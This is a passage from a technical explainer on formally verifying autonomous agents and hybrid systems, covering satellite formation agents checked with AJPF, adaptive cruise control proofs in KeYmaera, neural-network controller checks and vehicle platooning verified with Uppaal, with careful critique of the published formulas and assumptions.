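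The code gives the names of the percepts but not all the values they can take. Dennis and colleagues knew from the satellite's design that there were three thrusters, two banks and two fuel lines, and they allowed eight position names, one of which was "none". Plans were harder because the continuous engine generates their names at run time. But the agent passes each name on without examining it, so a single placeholder, `plan`, could represent them all.

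If every value were allowed, the table's four rows would yield 31 beliefs (8 + 3 + 12 + 8), with more than two billion possible combinations every time the percepts change. Dennis and colleagues therefore allowed only a few values in each run and listed them beside the result.

### A random world that AJPF searches completely

For model checking, a small verification environment replaced the other three engines. Whenever the agent acts, this environment picks a random set of the allowed shared beliefs and messages. AJPF branches at each random choice and follows every possible outcome, as it did with the search robot. For example, after the agent asks for a plan, a plan arrives in only some of the branches.

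To keep the search small, Dennis and colleagues assumed that reasoning is instantaneous and that actions take time, so percepts change only when the agent acts.

### What AJPF proved about one satellite

In such an environment, a plan may never arrive and a manoeuvre may never finish, so AJPF cannot prove without assumptions that the satellite will reach its position. For the search robot, AJPF proved an unconditional property and a theorem prover added the assumptions later. Here, Dennis and colleagues named each assumption and put it into the property itself, and AJPF checked the whole "if … then" statement. The table shortens the formulas slightly, and A marks the agent's most recent action.

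| Assumption | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Planning succeeds | □(A ask_for_plan ⇒ ◇B have_plan) | If the agent asks for a plan, it eventually believes it has one |
| Plan execution succeeds | □(A execute_plan ⇒ ◇B in_position) | If the agent executes the plan, it eventually believes it is in position |
| Changing fuel line succeeds | □(A change_line(t) ⇒ ◇¬B broken(t)) | If the agent changes the fuel line of thruster t, at some later moment it does not believe t is broken |
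| No irreparable breaks | □(B broken(t) ⇒ □¬B aborted) | If the agent believes t is broken, it never afterwards believes it has aborted because of thruster failure |
| Followers always respond | □(B₀ informed(f) ⇒ ◇B₀ maintaining(f)) | If the leader (agent 0) believes it has told follower f its position, it eventually believes f is maintaining that position |

The simplest theorem concerns a satellite that has to take the middle position in a line and whose thrusters never fail. If planning and plan execution succeed, the satellite's agent eventually believes it is maintaining that position. An agent that does nothing would meet both assumptions, since it never asks for a plan or executes one, but it would not satisfy the theorem because it would never believe it was in place.

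Dennis and colleagues then dropped the assumption about planning. If plan execution succeeds, the agent either eventually believes it is maintaining its position or never believes it has a plan to get there.

With thruster failures allowed, they proved the weaker result that if planning and plan execution succeed, the agent eventually believes either that it is maintaining its position or that a thruster is broken. To recover the original conclusion for failures of thruster x, they also assumed that changing x's fuel line succeeds and that x has no irreparable breaks.

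As with the search robot, these conclusions are about the agent's beliefs. Showing that those beliefs are true requires separate results about the hardware and sensors, which Dennis and colleagues do not supply. They doubt that anyone could guarantee that plan execution always succeeds, and suggest using probabilities instead, as the emergency-braking case does.

### Assumptions about the agent's own program

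The names of these assumptions suggest facts about hardware, but several of the formulas also depend on what the agent's program does. Dennis and colleagues do not raise this criticism, which is inferred from the code they print.

"No irreparable breaks" is the clearest example. The agent's own `abort` plan adds the belief that it has aborted, so the formula assumes that the agent never decides to abort after a thruster breaks. Suppose a programming mistake made the agent abort at the first sign of trouble with thruster x, even with a good spare fuel line. Every run in which x broke would then violate the assumption, and the theorem would still be true. The theorem therefore can't show that the agent properly uses its spare fuel line, which is what a reader would most want to know.

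"Changing fuel line succeeds" has the opposite fault: it can be true even when the repair has failed. The abstraction engine removes `broken(x)` after a short wait, whether or not fuel is flowing, and restores it only when a new reading arrives. The formula only requires the belief to be absent for one moment. If the thruster is then reported broken again, the agent aborts, and the theorem doesn't cover the run because the assumption "no irreparable breaks" rules it out.

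The assumptions about planning and execution are milder cases. The agent's program adds the beliefs `have_plan` and `in_position` after the corresponding percepts arrive. If a bug stopped the program from adding one of these beliefs, the fault would count as a failure of the outside world.

Stating the assumptions in terms of percepts would avoid this. For example, one could assume that the percept `close_to(middle)` eventually arrives after the agent executes a plan, and that thruster x is reported broken at most once. Engineers could test both assumptions on the hardware, and AJPF would have to verify that the agent responds correctly. AJPF's property language already has an operator for percepts.

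So the written assumptions did make it possible to find these problems, but a reader who relied on the names alone would miss them.

### A leader and four followers

Dennis and colleagues then added a leader, a purely software agent that tells four satellites which formation to adopt and assigns their positions. It can arrange them in a line or a square, and change from a square to a line if one satellite drops out.

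The leader has no abstraction engine, because it controls no hardware and its only inputs are messages. AJPF showed that if all four followers respond, the leader eventually believes they are in a line, and it proved the same for a square. For a leader that switches formations, AJPF proved that whenever the leader believes the satellites are in a square, it will eventually believe they are in a line.

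Each follower runs the program already checked for a single satellite. AJPF proved that if planning and plan execution succeed, a follower joining a line in the middle position eventually believes it has told the leader that it is in place. It also proved that a follower sends this message only when it believes it is in place.

The follower's theorem provides most of what is needed to discharge the leader's assumption that followers always respond. The deduction also requires the radio to carry the leader's instructions to the follower and the reply back. Dennis and colleagues do not carry out this deduction. To do so, they would also need more runs of AJPF, because the follower's results cover only the middle position, and they left thruster failures out of the group example to save time.

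The journal version of the paper includes measurements, missing from the preprint, that show how many states checking the two rescue robots separately can save. Checking the searcher's part of the message chain took 52 states and checking the lifter's took 28, while checking both robots together took 254.

The leader also has safety properties, and one of them contains a mistake. In words, it is that the leader never believes it has assigned satellite 1 to two positions at once. The printed formula is:

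□B₀ position(1,left) ⇒ ¬(B₀ position(1,middle) ∧ B₀ position(1,right))

Here □ applies only to the part before the arrow, so the condition is that the leader *always* believes satellite 1 is on the left. A leader that starts before assigning any positions never meets this condition, so the formula is true whatever the leader does later. AJPF could have verified the printed formula almost immediately, but it explored 2,751 states, which suggests that it checked a version with □ in front of the whole formula.

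Even with □ moved, the "and" in the last part of the formula should be "or". As written, the formula forbids only having all three positions at once, so a leader that assigned satellite 1 to both the left and the middle would pass. The companion property, that no two satellites share the left position, correctly uses "or". The error may be only in the printed paper, but readers have no other record of what AJPF checked.

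### What the checks cost

Dennis and colleagues ran AJPF on a 2.8 GHz dual-core laptop with 8 GB of memory. The figures below come from the journal version. Some differ slightly in the preprint, which lists 10 seconds instead of 12 for the simplest check.

| What AJPF checked | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| One satellite, no thruster failures | 33 | 12 s |
| One satellite, thruster x may fail | 2,754 | 9 min 4 s |
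| One satellite, all three thrusters may fail | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |
| Follower reports that it is in place | 602 | 5 min 33 s |
| Leader forms a line | 1,381 | 18 min 6 s |
| Leader forms a square | 1,892 | 29 min 58 s |
| Leader changes from square to line | 3,333 | 1 h 5 min 21 s |

The size of the search depends heavily on the number of percepts. The check without failures allowed two percepts, which can occur in four combinations. The check with three unreliable thrusters allowed eight, which can occur in 256 combinations, and it needed about 500 times as many states.

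AJPF also produced states slowly, at roughly one to five per second. To reach a new state, it has to run the agent program, including rules that search the agent's beliefs, and the leader uses many such rules. In the search-robot example, enlarging the area from nine squares to 36 raised the number of states for one property from 52 to 187, but the time rose from 31 seconds to 14 minutes. Dennis and colleagues attribute that increase to the GWENDOLEN implementation rather than to AJPF, so a faster checker would solve only part of the problem.

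### Errors that testing had missed

Before the verification, the developers tested the whole system quite hard. In simulation, a program they called a gremlin caused hardware failures at chosen points. In a laboratory with physical model satellites, they could push a satellite off course by hand.

AJPF still found situations that the agent could not handle, all involving information that changed very quickly. In one, a thruster broke after the agent had aborted. In another, a thruster that the agent had repaired was reported broken again. Dennis and colleagues added plans for these cases. In the final code, the agent drops its belief that the thruster is fixed when the thruster breaks after an abort, and it aborts when a repaired thruster is reported broken again.

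Finding these errors is the paper's best evidence that the method is useful, because the developers thought the program was working. It also supports the decision to let percepts arrive in any combination, since AJPF tries sequences that nobody had considered, whereas a gremlin causes only the failures that someone has planned. However, Dennis and colleagues do not report how many errors they found or how serious the errors were, and they do not compare the method with spending the same time on more tests.

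### Assumptions outside the theorems

Dennis and colleagues made the assumptions in their formulas explicit, but other restrictions on the proofs appear only in the description of the test set-up or the tables of results.

The most obvious case is the theorem about recovering from a failure of thruster x. As printed, it has four assumptions, all of which could be true while thruster y breaks and stops the satellite from reaching its position. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem holds only if the y and z thrusters keep working. They argue that the table of inputs makes this clear, since AJPF never supplied the percepts `broken(y)` and `broken(z)` in that check. The table does make it clear to someone who reads it, but anyone who copied only the theorem into a safety case would be copying a false statement.

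They left out these thrusters because AJPF checks the property by turning the formula into an automaton, and adding assumptions about y and z made the automaton too large to build in a reasonable time. Removing a percept from the environment makes the search smaller and the check faster. This creates an incentive to build a restriction into the environment instead of stating it as an assumption in the theorem, which works against the aim of the method.

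If AJPF has checked every run in which the percepts `broken(y)` and `broken(z)` never arrive, the verifier can fix the theorem simply by adding the assumption "thrusters y and z are never reported broken", without running AJPF again. The verifier can add the restriction to the middle position in the same way. With these additions, the theorem would be true as printed, and engineers would know they had two more assumptions to discharge.

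The rule that percepts change only when the agent acts is harder to deal with. After ordering a manoeuvre, the agent waits until it believes it is close to its position. If it takes no action while it waits, its percepts cannot change, so the search omits runs in which a thruster fails halfway through. AJPF does check runs in which a thruster fails as the manoeuvre starts, and these may leave the program in much the same state, but Dennis and colleagues do not show that every omitted run has an equivalent among those checked. The restriction matters especially because the errors AJPF found involved the timing of information.

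This rule is also difficult to write as a premise, because AJPF's property language has no operator for "at the next moment". A statement about when percepts may change would probably have to remain in English beside the theorem.

With these restrictions, the environment no longer over-approximates everything that can happen to the satellite, so AJPF's results are exhaustive only for the selected percepts, and only if new information never arrives between actions. The restrictions are still easier to find than assumptions inside a large hybrid automaton, because they are written in a paragraph and a few tables instead of executable code.

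### Attempts to make checking faster

Speed therefore matters because a faster check would allow more percepts. In *Using Agent JPF to Build Models for Other Model Checkers*, Dennis, Fisher and Webster (2013) extended AJPF to export a model of the agent program to SPIN or PRISM, two general-purpose model checkers, of which PRISM can also calculate probabilities. They state in the 2013 abstract that the export improves efficiency, but in a longer version, *Two-stage agent program verification* (2018), they claim only that it "potentially improves" it. AJPF still has to run the program along every path to build the model, so the export should help most when someone wants to check several properties of the same program.

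*A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning* (2016) instead translates a description of the agent directly into PRISM's language, bypassing AJPF because running every path in it takes so much computation. The result then depends on the translation being faithful, a risk that program model checking was supposed to avoid.

AJPF still has a reputation for slowness. *Model Checking of vGOAL* (2024), a paper on a different agent language, calls it particularly slow and cites experiments in which PRISM was significantly more efficient. The paper also reports good results for a checker built on an agent language's own interpreter.

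AJPF nevertheless remains in use as the checker for GWENDOLEN. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) describes it in that role and notes that the check runs off-line, so it does not slow the agent in operation. The extra work falls to the engineers, who have to decide which percepts to leave out.

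## Adaptive cruise control, joined to a proof about the car's motion

Dennis and colleagues left their assumptions about the external system unproved for the search robot and the satellites. For their third example, adaptive cruise control, they could draw on other researchers' analysis of the external system. Adaptive cruise control holds a car at a set speed and slows it when it gets too close to the car in front. Loos, Platzer and Nistor (2011), in *Adaptive Cruise Control*, proved that cars that obey certain rules never collide. Dennis and colleagues then wrote an agent to obey the same rules. The rule for combining proofs requires one result about the agent and one about everything else, and here both exist, though they don't quite fit together.

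### A program that contains physics

Loos and colleagues used the theorem prover KeYmaera, which proves statements about hybrid programs. Hybrid programs look like ordinary code, except that some steps are differential equations. The statement [α]φ means that φ is true after every possible run of program α. A run may stop at any moment, so a proof of [α]φ shows that φ holds throughout the journey, however long it is.

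The smallest program has two cars on a straight lane, a follower f and a leader ℓ, each with a position x, a speed v and an acceleration a. No car accelerates faster than A or brakes harder than B, and every car can brake at b or harder. At most ε seconds pass between one decision and the next. The program repeats these steps any number of times:

```
leader:     a_ℓ := *; ?(−B ≤ a_ℓ ≤ A)
follower:   a_f := *; ?(−B ≤ a_f ≤ −b)
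         ∪  ?Safe; a_f := *; ?(−B ≤ a_f ≤ A)
         ∪  ?(v_f = 0); a_f := 0
motion:     x' = v, v' = a for both cars, for at most ε seconds,
            while neither car moves backwards
```

Here `:= *` assigns any value, `?` lets the run continue only if the condition holds, and `∪` allows a free choice between alternatives. The leader may do anything its engine and brakes allow. The follower may always brake at b or harder, may do anything if the condition Safe holds, and may stand still if it has already stopped. So if the follower is moving and Safe is false, it must brake at b or harder.

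The program does not specify which permitted acceleration the follower picks, so a proof about the program covers every controller that stays within these limits. Researchers call such a set of permitted choices a control envelope.

### The safe distance

If the follower braked at b from now on, it would stop at x_f + v_f²/2b. If the leader braked as hard as possible, at B, it would stop at x_ℓ + v_ℓ²/2B. Loos and colleagues call the follower "safely behind" if its current position and its stopping point are both behind the leader's. If both cars travel at 30 metres per second, with b = 5 and B = 8 metres per second squared, the follower needs 90 metres to stop and the leader 56.25, so the gap must exceed 33.75 metres.

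The proof has to show that every round of the program preserves this relation. While the follower accelerates at a_f, its stopping point moves forward at the rate v_f(1 + a_f/b). That rate is zero if the follower brakes at b and negative if it brakes harder. The leader's stopping point moves at v_ℓ(1 + a_ℓ/B), which is never negative because the leader can't brake harder than B. So as long as the follower brakes at b or harder, its stopping point cannot catch up with the leader's.

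If the follower accelerates at A instead, its stopping point advances by 1 + A/b metres for every metre it drives. In ε seconds it drives εv_f + Aε²/2 metres. Adding this advance to the stopping point gives the condition Safe:

x_f + v_f²/2b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv_f) < x_ℓ + v_ℓ²/2B

With A = 2 and ε = 0.5, the follower drives 15.25 metres before its next decision, and its stopping point moves forward by 1.4 times that distance, or 21.35 metres. The required gap is therefore 33.75 + 21.35 = 55.1 metres. A direct calculation gives the same gap. After half a second the follower is travelling at 31 metres per second and needs another 96.1 metres to stop, so it travels 111.35 metres in total, 55.1 more than the leader's 56.25.

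At a gap between 34 and 55 metres, the follower can still avoid a crash, but only if it starts to brake now. (The model treats cars as points, so a real gap would have to include a car's length.)

The KeYmaera proof is longer. Loos and colleagues split it into cases by whether each car is braking, coasting or accelerating, and began with the most dangerous one, in which the leader brakes at B while the follower accelerates at A. They supplied one intermediate formula by hand, Safe with the elapsed time t in place of ε, and KeYmaera then completed the case with a little help on the arithmetic. The remaining cases followed because a leader that brakes less, or a follower that accelerates less, only makes the situation safer.

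The proof holds for any ε, but a larger ε requires a larger gap. In the example, raising ε from half a second to one second increases the gap to 77 metres. In *Efficiency Analysis of Formally Verified Adaptive Cruise Controllers*, Loos, Witmer and colleagues study this trade-off for cars that send each other updates by radio. A longer timeout makes an update more likely to arrive in time, but it lowers the acceleration a car can safely use.

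### From two cars to a highway

Loos and colleagues extended the result to any number of cars on any number of lanes. The single-lane case is fairly easy because each car tracks only the car ahead, and if one car is safely behind a second and the second is safely behind a third, the first is safely behind the third too.

Lane changes are harder, because manoeuvres that are safe separately can conflict. Suppose two cars merge into a lane at the same time, one ahead of a third car and one behind it. If other cars had to make room for merging cars, the car in the middle might have to slow down for the one ahead and speed up for the one behind. The model therefore lets a car enter a lane only where the gap is already big enough to leave a safe distance both ahead of it and behind it.

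This entry rule uses the 34-metre relation instead of the 55-metre condition. It works in the model because, in each round, every car makes a new decision after cars leave and enter lanes but before time passes, so a car reacts to a newcomer with no delay. Suppose instead that the car behind takes half a second to react. If a car enters 35 metres in front of it, both at 30 metres per second, and immediately brakes at 8 metres per second squared while the car behind is accelerating at 2, the car behind will hit the newcomer at about 14 metres per second, or 51 kilometres per hour.

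This example is an inference from the model printed by Loos and colleagues, who do not give it themselves. They do say that the cars receive sensor updates synchronously, and they leave asynchronous sensors to future work. But someone who reads only the theorem would have to notice the order of four steps in a program to see how much depends on synchronous updates. This assumption is a good example of what Dennis and colleagues mean by an opaque assumption.

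### What AJPF proved about the agent

Dennis and colleagues wrote an agent with the goal of driving at the speed limit. It believes it can accelerate if it believes the gap is safe and the driver is using neither pedal. If so, it accelerates, waits a while and checks its speed. Otherwise it waits until it believes it can. If the driver presses the accelerator, the agent passes the request on only if it believes the gap is safe and the driver isn't also braking. If it stops believing that the gap is safe, it brakes.

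Four percepts can reach this program: `safe`, `at_speed_limit`, `driver_accelerates` and `driver_brakes`. AJPF tried them in every combination, including a driver who presses both pedals at once, and proved:

□(A accelerate ⇒ B safe)

In words, whenever the car accelerates, the agent believes that it is a safe distance from the car in front. Strictly, A refers to the agent's most recent action, so the formula would also forbid the agent from losing this belief while its most recent action is still an order to accelerate. In the printed program, the agent can order the brakes only after it loses the belief, so the English sentence is probably closer to what AJPF checked. The check covered 7,127 states and took just under seven minutes.

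A separate program changes lanes according to the UK Highway Code, keeping to the left and overtaking on the right. AJPF proved that this agent moves right only if it believes that moving right is safe, and likewise for the left. With seven percepts, the check explored 8,366 states and took 23 minutes. As printed, the program has no plans for accelerating or braking, so neither check covers an agent that controls both speed and lane.

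### The missing term

When Dennis and colleagues reproduce the condition Safe in their preprint, they leave out the term εv_f. What remains is:

x_f + v_f²/2b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2) < x_ℓ + v_ℓ²/2B

The journal version also omits the term. Both the conference paper and the technical report by Loos, Platzer and Nistor include it, so the omission is a copying error.

For the two cars at 30 metres per second, the shortened condition requires a gap of only 34.1 metres instead of 55.1. It adds 35 centimetres for half a second of reaction time, in which the car covers more than 15 metres. A car using it could accelerate at a gap of 35 metres, and if the leader then braked hard, they would have the same 51-kilometre-an-hour crash as before. The mistake is easy to overlook because the units still match and the two formulas agree when the follower is standing still.

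AJPF could not have caught this error, because during the check the percept `safe` either arrives or does not, and no distance is involved. AJPF would give the same verdict for the correct formula, the shortened one, or a faulty sensor that always reported "safe". Dennis and colleagues state that they assume "safe" is calculated correctly, and that they wanted to show only that the agent's extra goals and traffic rules do not make it break the safety constraints. They also tested the agent in a Java simulation that calculated Safe. The paper does not include the simulation's code, so the error may be only in the printed formula.

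Joining the two proofs requires a bridging assumption that whenever the agent believes `safe`, the condition Safe is true. Anyone who writes this assumption out in full must include the formula for Safe, and can then compare it with the one KeYmaera checked. Separating the proofs made that comparison possible but did not ensure that anyone made it before the journal version appeared.

### What the hybrid proof requires of the agent

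Even with the right formula, the AJPF results cover only part of what the hybrid program requires. They concern what the agent must believe before it accelerates or changes lane. A car that never changes speed or lane satisfies both properties, but it will hit the leader if the leader slows down and stays slow.

| What the hybrid program requires | Coverage by the published agent checks |
|---|---|
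| Accelerate only when Safe is true | Partial: the agent must *believe* the gap is safe |
| Hold speed, or brake more gently than b, only when Safe is true | None, although the plan for holding speed has a suitable guard |
| If moving when Safe is false, brake at b or harder | None, although one plan orders braking |
| Decide again within ε seconds | None: the properties don't mention time in seconds |
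| Keep acceleration between −B and A | None: this depends on the engine and brakes |
| Enter a lane only with safe gaps ahead and behind | Partial: the agent must *believe* the change is safe |
| Keep a safe gap in both lanes while moving between them | None |

The proof also depends on facts outside the agent. The cars must start a safe distance apart. Each car must receive accurate positions and speeds within ε seconds and correctly identify the car ahead. A chosen acceleration must take effect at once, and the leader must never decelerate faster than B, for example by hitting a wall.

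Braking is the most serious omission. The agent's only plan for braking on its own initiative is:

`-safe : {~B driver_brakes, ~B safe} ← perf(brake)`

The minus sign means that the plan starts when the agent *loses* the belief that the gap is safe. Suppose the driver switches on cruise control 40 metres behind the leader, with both cars at 30 metres per second. The hybrid program allows this starting position but requires the follower to brake immediately. The agent has never believed the gap to be safe, so it cannot lose that belief, and the plan doesn't start. The agent's other plan makes it wait until it can accelerate. As printed, the program issues no command while the car continues towards the leader. This case is inferred from the code. Dennis and colleagues do not mention it, and a lower-level controller might prevent the crash.

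AJPF could have searched for the fault if someone had asked it to check another property:

□(¬B safe ⇒ ◇(A brake ∨ B safe))

This means that whenever the agent does not believe the gap is safe, it eventually either brakes or comes to believe the gap is safe. The printed program appears to violate this property in any run where `safe` never arrives and the driver touches neither pedal. The property is weaker than the hybrid program's requirement, because it allows the agent to take much longer than ε seconds.

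### Contracts inside one prover

One way to avoid such mismatches is to state both halves in the same logic. *Change and Delay Contracts for Hybrid System Component Verification* (Müller, Mitsch and colleagues, 2017) does this in KeYmaera X, the successor to KeYmaera. Each component has a controller and some physical motion, and communicates with the others only through ports. Input ports have assumptions about the values that arrive, and output ports have guarantees about the values that leave.

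In their example, a robot receives suggested speeds from a remote control while an obstacle, such as a person, moves nearby. The robot has to stop if the obstacle is too close. The obstacle's contract guarantees that between two measurements its position changes by at most S(t − t⁻), where S is its top speed and t − t⁻ is the elapsed time. Because this limits how far the obstacle can be from its last measured position, the robot's own proof only has to show that the robot keeps its distance from that position, without modeling how the obstacle moves.

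The contract has to include the elapsed time because splitting a system into components means analyzing each component's motion separately. Otherwise, the robot could drive for two seconds in its proof while the obstacle moves for only half a second in its own. Müller and colleagues therefore give all components the same clock, which no component may change.

Before connecting two ports, the designer must prove that the guarantee on one side implies the assumption on the other. In an example from *Tactical Contract Composition for Hybrid System Component Verification* (Müller, Mitsch and colleagues, 2018), an output that is at most 5 fits an input that must be at most 10, but not one that must be at most 2. The missing term would have made this check fail, because a sensor component that reports "safe" at any gap above 34.1 metres does not guarantee the 55.1 metres that the controller assumes.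 Once the component proofs and compatibility checks are done, KeYmaera X can construct the proof for the whole system automatically. The 2018 version also allows for sensor error by letting measured values differ from true values by up to a fixed amount.

The designer also has to consider how the components are connected. In *Contract-Based Design for Hybrid Dynamical Systems and Invariance Properties*, Belamfedel Alaoui and Saoud (2024) call a contract weakly satisfied if its guarantee holds for as long as its assumption has held. They prove that weak satisfaction is enough when components form a chain, but that a loop requires a stronger kind. Cars in one lane form a chain, because each reacts only to the car ahead. The two robots carrying a beam formed a loop, which is why their contracts needed the one-step delay. The paper provides the theory, but no tool for checking whether a given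 system satisfies its contract.

### Checking a neural network against the envelope

The gap between the agent and the hybrid program also arose with other kinds of controller. In *Connecting Safety Verification with Implementable Hybrid Programs*, Loos writes that the only way the earlier work offered to verify that a given controller stays within the proved limits was to check by hand.

A technique called ModelPlex now does much of this work. It turns a control envelope into a formula that compares the values just before a decision with those just after it. For the two-car program, with a⁺ for the follower's new acceleration, the main part of the formula would be:

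(−B ≤ a⁺ ≤ −b) ∨ (Safe ∧ −B ≤ a⁺ ≤ A) ∨ (v_f = 0 ∧ a⁺ = 0)

ModelPlex derives a formula from the proved program, so nobody has to copy the safe distance by hand. The formula covers accelerating, holding speed and braking together. A car that holds its speed 40 metres behind the leader violates the formula, although the same car satisfies the property that AJPF checked.

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, use such formulas to check neural networks, which have no plans or guards for anyone to read. A simplified car from Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, shows the idea. The car's position p must stay above zero, and a network sets its velocity v at least once every T seconds. KeYmaera X proves that the car is safe if every chosen velocity satisfies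 p + Tv > 0. What remains is a question about the network alone, where v⁺ is its output:

p > 0 ⇒ p + Tv⁺ > 0

For example, if T is 2 seconds and p is 10 metres, any velocity above −5 metres per second passes. A network that passes at every positive position keeps the car at a positive position until the next decision, when the same argument applies, so the guarantee has no time limit. Tools that follow the network and the physics together usually give guarantees that cover only seconds of driving.

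Realistic formulas are harder to check because they contain terms such as v², and most network verifiers accept only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues built a tool that breaks the question into pieces these verifiers can handle and can list every region of inputs in which the network makes an unsafe choice. On a standard benchmark for avoiding mid-air collisions by climbing or descending, they proved safety for unlimited time in some scenarios and mapped the failures in others. Their cruise control example assumes that the car in front always drives at constant speed, which is more restrictive than the assumption Loos, Platzer and Nistor make. A car whose network passes this check could therefore still hit a car in front that brakes.

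Prebet and colleagues removed this restriction for a car on a single highway lane. The other car may be ahead or behind, and may speed up or brake at any time. The network's car may take any time up to T to react, and its braking power may vary within limits. The ModelPlex formula can serve this system in three ways:

- A monitor checks each action as the car drives and replaces an unsafe one with a fallback such as braking.
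- A shield lets the network choose, but only among the actions that the formula permits.
- A verifier checks the network in advance, for every state the proof covers.

The monitor needs only the controller's inputs and outputs, so it could also work with a GWENDOLEN agent. The advance check would be harder to apply to such an agent, because the agent's choices depend on its beliefs and intentions as well as on the current distances and speeds. All three assume accurate distances and speeds, which are harder to obtain when a second neural network has to estimate them from camera images.

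Prebet and colleagues verified two networks trained in highway-env, the simulator that came with the case study, and found many unsafe choices. They also found that the simulator did not match the written specification they had based their proof on. They tried to correct the inconsistencies but still found many counterexamples, which they take as a sign of problems in the training environment. In effect, the networks had learned to drive under different assumptions from those in the proof. The researchers found this mismatch because the proof's assumptions were explicit formulas that they could compare with the simulator.

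## Vehicle platoons, where beliefs and timing are checked separately

The proof about cruise control requires each car to make a new decision within ε seconds. AJPF could not check this, because its formulas can express "eventually" but not "within five seconds". Timing matters at least as much in a platoon, a line of vehicles driving close together on a motorway, with a professional driver in the first and automatic control in the others. *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning* (Kamali, Dennis and colleagues, 2016) presents agents that let vehicles join and leave a platoon. It checks the agents' beliefs with AJPF and the platoon's timing with a second tool, then proves a theorem that combines the two sets of results.

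### How a vehicle joins and leaves

Each vehicle has mostly the same layers as the satellites. Kamali and colleagues ran the agents in a car-racing simulator and on outdoor rovers. The University of Liverpool's page *Autonomous Vehicle Platooning* (2016) has a video and a link to the full model.

To join in the middle of a platoon, in front of a vehicle X, a newcomer goes through these steps:

1. It asks the leader for a place in front of X.
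2. If the platoon has room for another vehicle, the leader tells X to drop back. Once X reports a gap of about 17 metres, the leader sends the newcomer an agreement.
3. The newcomer's human driver steers into the gap.
4. Its automatic speed controller takes over and approaches the vehicle ahead.
5. When it is less than 20 metres from that vehicle, its automatic steering takes over too, and it tells the leader that it has joined.
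6. The leader tells X to close up again, to about 5 metres, and then sends the newcomer a confirmation.

A vehicle joining at the rear needs no gap, so the leader can agree at once. To leave, a vehicle asks the leader for permission, drops back from the vehicle ahead, returns control of speed and steering to its driver, changes lane and reports that it has left.

The leader handles one request at a time. Otherwise, one vehicle might drop back to leave while the vehicle behind it drops back to let a newcomer in. If the first vehicle left before the newcomer arrived, the platoon might try to close the large gap and hit the newcomer.

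| Step | Safety requirement |
|---|---|
| Changing lane to join | Only after the leader has agreed |
| Switching on automatic control | Only in the correct lane, after approaching the vehicle ahead |
| Switching on automatic steering | Only when close enough to the vehicle ahead |
| Leaving | Only with the leader's permission, except in an emergency |
| Switching off automatic control to leave | Only at the maximum spacing |

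Read literally, the second requirement conflicts with the procedure, because the automatic speed controller brings the newcomer closer. The property that Kamali and colleagues verified covers only the lane: a vehicle that never believes it has changed lane never switches on automatic speed control.

### Beliefs without clocks

The first requirement becomes this formula, with the names shortened:

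□(G join ⇒ (¬D change_lane W B agreed))

D p means that the agent performs action p, and W means "unless". Whenever the agent has the goal of joining, it does not order a lane change unless it has come to believe that the leader has agreed.

Kamali and colleagues then give what they call an instance of this property:

□(G join ∧ ¬B agreed) ⇒ □¬D change_lane

This is much weaker, because it covers only runs in which the agreement never comes. A vehicle that changes lane first and receives the agreement ten seconds later satisfies it. They print their other safety properties in the weaker form too, "for the sake of brevity". The printed steering property therefore allows a vehicle to switch on automatic steering 60 metres behind the next one and get closer afterwards. They say the W form could also express these properties, but they don't say which form AJPF checked in each case.

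The property about leaving has a different weakness. It requires that an agent never switch off automatic speed control if it never believes it has permission to leave. This protects the spacing only if the leader waits for the gap to open before giving permission. Kamali and colleagues say the leader does wait, but in their list of steps the vehicle opens the gap after it receives permission. If the list were right, a vehicle could return control to its driver five metres behind the next vehicle without violating the property.

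AJPF took about 12 hours to check one agent. The journal version of *Formal verification of autonomous vehicle platooning* (Kamali, Dennis and colleagues, 2017) gives the time as about 20 minutes, but it does not explain the difference, and its conclusion still mentions 12 hours. Both versions rule out using AJPF on a whole platoon.

Checking every combination of messages and percepts was infeasible, so Kamali and colleagues used two small automata, one for communication and one for the vehicle, to supply only the inputs that seemed realistic. As they acknowledge, the check therefore does not cover completely unanticipated input, the kind of input with which AJPF had found the errors in the satellite program.

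### Clocks without beliefs

The second tool, Uppaal, is a model checker for timed automata, which are automata with clocks. All clocks run at rate 1, so timed automata are a simple case of the rectangular automata that an algorithm can check. A transition can reset clocks to zero. Jump conditions and invariants work as they did for the thermostat, but they constrain clocks instead of the temperature. Suppose a successful lane change takes between 15 and 25 seconds. The vehicle's automaton resets a clock x when the agent orders the change, may report success only when x ≥ 15, and must stop waiting by x = 25.

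Kamali and colleagues modelled a leader and three followers. Each follower consists of one automaton for the vehicle and its surroundings and another for the agent and its communications. The agent's automaton contains the messages and commands that go in and out, but no beliefs, goals or plans. One of the properties they checked is:

A□(a2.join_completed ⇒ 50 ≤ a2.process_time ≤ 90)

Here A means "on all paths", and a2 is one of the followers. In words, a completed join always takes between 50 and 90 seconds. Another property is that when a newcomer is ready to change lanes, the vehicle behind its intended place has already opened the gap.

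Uppaal verified these properties in less than three seconds. AJPF's checks took thousands of times longer, but they searched a running program instead of a small model. Uppaal's search was also fast because the leader handles requests one at a time, so the vehicles can interleave their actions in only a few ways.

### Theorem 1

The theorem covers two vehicles, and Kamali and colleagues say it generalizes easily to more. V₁ and V₂ are timed automata for the vehicles and their surroundings, A₁ and A₂ are the agent programs, and Comms is a timed automaton for the communication between them. A prime marks a simplified version. V₁′, V₂′ and Comms′ have no time limits, and A₁′ and A₂′ have no beliefs or goals. φₐ is a property about agents, and φₜ is a property about time.

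Let S = V₁ ∥ A₁ ∥ Comms ∥ A₂ ∥ V₂. If

- (a) V₁′ ∥ A₁ ∥ Comms′ ⊨ φₐ,
- (b) V₂′ ∥ A₂ ∥ Comms′ ⊨ φₐ, and
- (c) V₁ ∥ A₁′ ∥ Comms ∥ A₂′ ∥ V₂ ⊨ φₜ,

then S ⊨ φₐ ∧ φₜ.

AJPF establishes (a) and (b), and Uppaal establishes (c).

Removing a time limit can only add behaviours, so V₁′ and Comms′ over-approximate V₁ and Comms. Since φₐ holds for the first agent with these simplified versions, it also holds of V₁ ∥ A₁ ∥ Comms. The same argument applies to the second agent. Each agent's part of φₐ concerns that agent alone, and adding the other vehicle can only rule out behaviours, so φₐ holds of the whole system S.

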